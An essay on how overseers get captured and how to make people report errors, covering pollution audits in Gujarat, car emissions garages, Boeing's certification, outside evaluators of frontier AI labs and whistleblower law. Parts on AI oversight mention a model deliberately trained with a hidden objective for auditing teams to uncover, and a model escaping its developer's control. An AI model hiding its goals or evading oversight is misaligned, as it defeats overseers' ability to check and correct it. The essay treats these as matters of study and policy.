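Economists usually analyse capture as a deal between the overseer and the overseen. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, showed that such coalitions can greatly reduce both supervisory effort and the information that reaches the top of an organisation. If a report would cost the overseen company G, the company will pay up to G for silence. Whoever relies on the overseer must therefore make reporting worth more to her than the company's best offer. Later versions of the model assume that each dollar the company spends on a secret deal is worth only k dollars to the overseer, because such deals are awkward and risky. The reward for reporting must then be at least k × G. If correcting the credit model would cost the bank $1 million and k is 0.3, the reward must be at least $300,000. The bank can also offer a renewed contract or a well-paid job, which are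 much harder to prosecute than cash.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, a court order in the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but these safeguards achieved little. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

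Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants subject to these private audits around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For two years, the researchers assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random and paid them from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. Engineering colleges that didn't compete for this work made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

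Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, often only just within it, where a reading would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, to around 6 per cent. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old one. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

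The researchers assigned plants at random, so the experiment can show that the whole package caused these changes. It also largely rules out that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This is evidence that auditors who are close to their clients still respond to incentives.

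The experiment can't isolate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checking, because every plant under the new system got all three. Pay for accuracy began a year later, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that it improved reporting further. But this comparison isn't randomized, and auditors may have become more careful as they got used to the colleges' visits.

The sums involved suggest that the parts depended on one another. The best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the worst-paid, and a plant facing closure could easily have offered more, so by Tirole's logic the accuracy bonus alone would have been too small. Duflo and colleagues reason that higher pay without re-checks would leave room for side payments, and that re-checks without random assignment would still give auditors a reason to be known as lenient. The higher fee can't explain much by itself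 either, because it brought auditors about 21,000 rupees more per audit, while measuring properly cost them about 26,000 more.

### Garages that compete for customers

This kind of capture can get worse when people can choose among more inspectors. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits, and state rules prevent them from competing freely on price. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in a 2013 paper. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

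The researchers didn't assign competitors at random, and a busy district may differ from a quiet one in ways that affect test results. But Pierce and Snyder had found earlier that inspectors who worked at several garages became stricter or more lenient to match each one. As in Gujarat, the same people behaved differently under different business conditions.

A garage could lose its licence for passing a car that polluted too much, but that risk was remote, whereas an angry customer could go to another garage the next year. AI developers who can choose among a dozen competing evaluators would have the same option.

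### Inspectors who want a job

Overseers who don't depend on the firms they inspect for business may still hope to be hired by them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, many of whom later took private jobs, and found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners were also lenient to other prospective employers, and the resulting patents attracted fewer citations. These last two findings would be hard to explain if firms were simply hiring the examiners who best understood their work and had good reasons to approve their applications.

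The hope of a private-sector job can also make overseers tougher. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Overall, those who went on to law firms that defend companies against the commission had pursued their cases more aggressively, though the study found some evidence of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington. Law firms may want to hire lawyers who know how to win, which would give those hoping for such jobs a reason to win cases for the commission.

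The prospect of a job at an AI developer can make an evaluator more rigorous or more lenient, depending on what the developer values. The developer might hire her because she found a flaw that its own staff had missed, or because she was easy to work with. Banning such moves for a year or two would limit the incentive to be lenient, but in a small field it would also discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators.

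### Boeing employees who certified Boeing

Before an American airliner can carry passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify its design. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. These employees act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays and promotes them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. It contributed to both crashes that led to the shareholders' case against Boeing's directors. A congressional committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS from the FAA, and that some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of a worrying test result and not passed it on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role perceived potential undue pressure.

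The crashes cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, but the company's stake in safety didn't automatically give its certifying engineers a reason to object. Day to day, they answered to managers who were racing to catch up with a new Airbus. Capture wasn't the only cause of the failure, since Boeing's engineers had also assumed that pilots would respond to a fault much faster than they did. Delegation had also coexisted with a very good safety record for decades. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and allowed the agency to fine a manufacturer's managers for interfering with them.

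### How outside evaluators reach an AI model

Outside evaluators generally can't study an unreleased AI model without its developer's permission, so they depend on developers for access even if they take no money from them. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, relies on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large numbers of free tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage.

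Another evaluator, Apollo Research, takes a different view of payment in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), arguing that evaluators should receive fair pay as part of an evaluation industry modelled on larger, older ones. The Gujarat experiment partly supports this. Its auditors earned more than the market rate and became more honest, but the plants couldn't choose them or set their fees. Donations also remove the dependence on fees, but they limit how much work an evaluator can do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's largest study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over 11 weeks.

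METR's terms of access have varied a good deal. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for a joint study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's writing about misalignment, the danger that its models pursue aims nobody intended. In November, METR published its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

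| Study | What the evaluators saw | What a company could keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR, four companies | Internal models, their raw reasoning and other private information | Any private information about itself; it could also drop out without anyone announcing it |
| Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* | Anthropic's internal risk report | The whole review or any part of it |
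| METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) | Internal data and about 15 interviews with staff | Any private information |

METR is unusually frank about how this dependence affects its work. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies led it to offer the silent exit from the four-company study and to contest relatively few redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and outsiders cannot judge how important those claims were.

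### What METR published about Anthropic

METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic repeatedly. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the review came out without redactions or changes to its conclusions.

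In its November findings, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and describe in general terms what they covered, so readers know how much of the argument they can't check.

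An evaluator with private access can also compare a company's public statements with its internal ones. Brinsa (2026) describes an example in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

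METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its expectations for future models, not its observations of current ones, so it is unclear whether METR's criticism influenced the decision.

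These publications are hard to reconcile with complete capture, since an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic wouldn't have written them, but they can't rule out a milder bias. METR's conclusions about catastrophic risk were mostly reassuring, and nobody has seen how it would treat a finding that could stop a release worth billions of dollars.

### Guests and bank examiners

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture had formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to corporate clients, so it has a commercial reason not to offend Anthropic,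 though a firm of its size hardly depends on one partner.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic can no longer veto their findings. It can still require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

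Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they supervise. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably withdraw the invitation. SE Gyges (2026) makes this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and adds that METR has too few staff and too many friends at the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

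That essay appeared in September, before the critical reviews of October and November, which weaken its claim that METR can't act as a meaningful check. Its point about revocable access still holds. If METR expects a damaging report to end its access, even staff who care only about public safety have to weigh issuing that report against everything they could learn later. A legal right of access would remove this conflict. It would also let a second evaluator repeat a sample of METR's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out in October that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

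### Directors and trustees without shares

Some AI companies have tried to place control with people who gain nothing from a release. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and most of the directors who later controlled its commercial arm held no shares in it. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The company was about to let staff sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

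Because the directors held no shares, they were free to act against the company's financial interests. But they needed the cooperation of employees and investors who stood to lose a lot of money. Money was probably not the employees' only motive, since many were loyal to Altman and the directors explained their decision poorly.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A nonprofit foundation now appoints the directors of the commercial company, and the foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. At the time, every member of the foundation's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The foundation also received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. A delayed release could therefore shrink the foundation's budget, which gives its directors a reason to avoid delays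 even if they own no shares themselves.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of that company's board, has no such holding. Its trustees choose their own successors, which stops investors from replacing them one by one. But Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless, partly because the company hadn't published how large that majority had to be. If shareholders kept this power after the stock market listing and the founders' 50.1 per cent of votes counts towards the majority, no group of investors could use it without the founders' help, and the trustees' independence from investors would depend partly on the founders.

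Anthropic's trustees can replace directors, but they rely on others to tell them when they should. METR's staff can see a great deal inside the company but can't compel it to do anything. The trust would be a stronger check if METR reported to it directly, without redactions, and if the trustees could decide whether METR stays.

### Licences for evaluators

American legislators have proposed schemes for approving evaluators, but not all of these schemes cover who selects the evaluators. The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some injury claims. The attorney general could have withdrawn a certifier's licence if it lost its independence from the industry or if a model it had certified caused serious harm.

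That would have given certifiers something to lose. But developers would have chosen among them, and the legal defence that came with a certificate would have given developers more reason to pick a lenient certifier. The market for emissions tests in New York is similar. The attorney general could have countered this incentive by assigning certifiers to developers instead of only licensing them.

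The VET AI Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2024, would have the federal standards agency NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators and set up a committee to consider how to certify them. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### Something to lose and nothing to gain

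If an independent person can check an overseer's work, she should have something to lose when it is inaccurate. An engineering college can repeat a pollution reading within days, but nobody can check in the same way a judgment that a model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If no catastrophe follows, the evaluator may have been right or just lucky. A heavy penalty for missing a disaster could push her to issue false warnings, as rating agencies seem to have done after 2010. For such judgments, it is safer to make sure that she gains nothing from a favourable verdict, and to accept that she will work hard mainly out of conscience and concern for her reputation.

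Much of an evaluator's work is easier to check than that. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. A public body could test evaluators with planted flaws, much as a bank can test its reviewers with seeded errors, and assign more work to those who find them. Evaluators would then compete to find faults, and the developers wouldn't decide who won. The test would be fair only if every evaluator had access to the model's weights and training data.

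## Silence and refusal among people who fear blame

A bank can plant errors to test its loan reviewer, but it often learns of a real one only if she reports it. Suppose she confirms a loan refusal and realises the next day that it was based on another man's debts. The bank fines her $2,500 for each missed error it traces, and it traces one in five. Reporting this one would cost her $2,500, while keeping quiet would cost her $500 on average, so she saves an average of $2,000 by keeping quiet. If the bank doubles the fine to make her more careful, that saving rises to $4,000.

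### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same ridge about six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System the next year to collect such warnings. Pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend them, so the FAA had NASA receive the reports.

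The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the protection for pilots who report their own violations. NASA stamps the part of the form with the pilot's name on it, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. The FAA doesn't use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still put the violation on her record, but it won't fine or suspend her if she broke the rule inadvertently, reported it within ten days and had no other violation on record from the previous five years.

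The protection covers a pilot's near miss, but not crimes, accidents or mistakes that reveal a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. Air traffic controllers come under a separate scheme.

The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of errors. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, from an American pilots' association, notes that pilots often file a report to obtain the waiver, which is most useful to a pilot who expects the FAA to find out anyway. If reports rise from 300 to 450 a year, pilots may be making 50 per cent more mistakes, or they may be making the same 1,000 mistakes but reporting 45 per cent of them instead of 30 per cent. The reports can show that a runway sign confuses people and how it does so, but not how often it happens.

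In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected the better-led teams to make fewer medication errors, but found that they had more recorded errors. The most likely explanation is that their nurses were more willing to talk about mistakes. A manager who rewards a low count of reported errors may therefore be discouraging staff from reporting them.

### Honest error and recklessness

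Aviation regulators call their approach "just culture". EU law defines it as not punishing front-line staff for actions or decisions that fit their training and experience, while not tolerating gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The psychologist James Reason proposed a substitution test for telling these apart: would someone else with similar training probably have made the same mistake in the same situation?

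A loan reviewer who opens the credit file but misses a mismatched initial would probably pass this test. She would fail it if she approved files unread while her colleagues read theirs. If everyone with her quota skims the files, the test suggests that the fault lies with the manager who set the quota.

An employer can promise to apply such a test, but the promise doesn't bind prosecutors. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, overrode a safeguard on an automated medicine cabinet, took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative and gave it to a patient, who died. She admitted the mistake at once. A jury convicted her of negligent homicide in 2022, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. She had missed several warnings, so an employer with a just culture might have punished her too. But other nurses could reasonably conclude that a prompt confession wouldn't protect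 them.

### Controllers in the Netherlands and Denmark

In December 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to brake because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. In its final verdict, in 2002, the court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment. Julian Moxon reported in *Flight International* that, according to the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, the prosecution had halved the number of incident reports from controllers.

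*What is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009), a master's thesis by a former Dutch aviation police officer, also shows a dip in controllers' reports in 2001. The dip came before the final verdict, which suggests that years of facing prosecution can silence people even if no penalty follows. But two Dutch airlines whose accidents led to criminal investigations told Houtman they had seen no fall in reports, even though a court sentenced pilots in one of the cases. The controllers and pilots he interviewed seldom gave fear of prosecution as their first reason for not reporting. They also mentioned shame and the inconvenience of filing a report.

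Denmark has aviation incident records from before and after it protected people who report. In 1997 a freedom of information law required its aviation regulator to disclose the contents of incident reports. In 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*. In 2001 parliament made reports confidential, barred prosecutors from using them against the person reporting, and made failing to report an offence.

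Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records a rise of more than 75 per cent in flight reports. In 2002 the regulator received 3,617 reports, including about 870 on air traffic control. Controllers had previously filed about 15 a year, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic service. That increase is far too large to be explained by a change in how many mistakes controllers made. But parliament introduced the duty to report and the protection from punishment together, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

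The Danish regulator also learned from the reports that private pilots kept straying onto runways, mainly at one airport with a complicated layout, and ran a campaign about it. Reported cases rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. Reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year, close to the 2002 total, so the later fall probably wasn't just because people lost interest in reporting.

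### Two security chiefs in court

A company's chief information security officer oversees its defences against hackers, and two American cases made many people in this job fear for themselves.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in 2016, when hackers copied the data of about 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to it days before he learned of the new one. His team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign an agreement falsely stating that they had taken no data. He didn't tell the commission. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing its investigation and concealing a crime, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. The charges concerned what he did after the breach, not his failure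 to prevent it. If he had reported it promptly, he would almost certainly have avoided prosecution.

The SolarWinds case is more troubling for an honest overseer. Russian hackers hid malicious code in the company's software and used it to enter American government networks, a breach that came to light in 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. Its evidence included internal messages and presentations in which staff had described weaknesses. According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, industry leaders feared that the case would discourage security chiefs from documenting vulnerabilities.

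A judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims in July 2024 but let a narrow fraud claim against Brown proceed, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). In July 2025 the two sides told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle, but in November the SEC dropped the case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives the agency's discretion as the only reason.

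The SEC argued that the company's public statements contradicted what its staff knew. A company can remove that contradiction by making its public statements more honest or by writing less down internally. Writing less down is easier, but it leaves the next security chief without a list of what needs fixing.

### Who would refuse the job

Surveys suggest that security chiefs and compliance officers worry about liability, but the best-known surveys come from companies that sell to them. Proofpoint and BlackFog sell security software, and Thomson Reuters sells information to compliance departments.

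| Sponsor | Who answered | Question, in summary | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint, 2024 | 1,600 security chiefs in 16 countries | Are you concerned about personal, financial and legal liability in your role? | 66% |
| Proofpoint, 2024 | The same people | Would you refuse to join a company without liability insurance for its officers, or similar cover? | 72% |
| BlackFog, 2024 | 400 IT managers in the US and Britain | Have stories of personal liability worsened your opinion of the role? | 70% |
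| Thomson Reuters, 2016 | More than 300 compliance staff at financial firms | Do you expect compliance officers' personal liability to grow over the next year? | 60% |

People can express concern in a survey without acting on it, and none of the figures here shows how many people turned down a job. Like the survey of doctors about defensive medicine, these figures probably overstate how much behaviour has changed. The answer about insurance may matter most, because an insured security chief has much less of her own money at stake.

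Company directors provide better evidence, since researchers can see who took the job and what they were paid. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang found in 2009 that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act increased directors' work and legal risk, their pay rose and the premiums for their liability insurance doubled. Firms could still fill their boards, but with more lawyers and retired executives and fewer current executives, who had the most recent experience. The act also increased demand for independent directors, so risk explains only part of these changes.

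### Shares as the price of silence

An employer can also use pay to discourage overseers from speaking. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign its exit papers. He risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the story appeared, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so. It removed the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from their promises. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said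 he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI similar powers.

In Tirole's model of capture, a company that wants to buy silence has to find the money and hide the payment. OpenAI had to do neither, because its exit terms used an ordinary contract to put at risk shares that employees already owned. Nobody knows how many people kept quiet because of these terms. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing their concerns.

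### What AI staff may now report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, limits such contracts. Under California's *§ 1107.1* (2025), the developer of a highly capable model may not prevent certain employees from reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, or punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

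Under California Labor Code *§ 1107* (2025), a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control. An employee who foresees 40 deaths can't rely on this part of the law unless the company has also broken a rule.

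The law also leaves out many overseers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees may report violations of the law, but only those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule. Outside evaluators and contractors, whom developers often hire to test models, have no protection. An earlier draft covered contractors, but legislators removed them, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The section doesn't protect an employee who goes to the press, so it wouldn't have covered a public warning like Kokotajlo's.

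A company that retaliates faces a state penalty of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer, but a lawsuit by the employee could cost it much more. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He had left xAI in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

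No U.S. federal whistleblower law specifically covers AI staff. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan Senate bill, would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026 two of its sponsors proposed nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither proposal had become law by August, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote. Existing securities law protects staff at listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, so it could help an engineer whose employer had misled investors about a danger.

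### Paying people to speak

Some American laws pay whistleblowers as well as protecting them. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive up to 30 per cent of what it recovers.

The evidence for these rewards is fairly good. A 2010 study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 large corporate frauds. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and whistleblowers can often seek rewards under the False Claims Act, but only 14 per cent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but a 2021 study by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos compared American courts that interpreted the act more generously with those that interpreted it less generously.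 It found that larger expected rewards led to more lawsuits and that the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests that the additional claims were not mostly frivolous.

These schemes pay rewards out of money the government recovers. SB 53 offers no reward, and if a dangerous model is legal, there is no fine to fund one.

### Lenient for reported errors, severe for hidden ones

The aviation schemes and Sullivan's conviction both suggest treating people leniently if they report an error and severely if they hide it. The loan reviewer will report her mistake only if reporting it costs her less than the $500 she expects to lose by keeping quiet. The bank can encourage reporting by reducing the penalty for reported errors or raising it for hidden ones.

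Leniency can make reviewers careless. Suppose the reviewer notices 60 per cent of her missed errors soon afterwards. If she reports them and the bank forgives them, the average cost to her of missing an error falls from $500 to $200, so she has less reason to check in the first place.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 how to avoid this. The bank should charge her slightly less for a reported error than silence would cost her on average. If she would pay $100 to avoid the embarrassment of reporting, a charge of $390 is low enough to make her report, and a missed error still costs her $490 in total. The FAA uses cruder limits, such as keeping the violation on record and refusing the waiver to anyone with another violation in the past five years.

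A reviewer who approves files without reading them is a harder problem. She doesn't know which of her decisions were wrong, so she has nothing to report or hide, and a heavy penalty for concealment gives her another reason not to read the files. The bank would have to penalise her for skipping the check, which it could detect by planting errors in some files.
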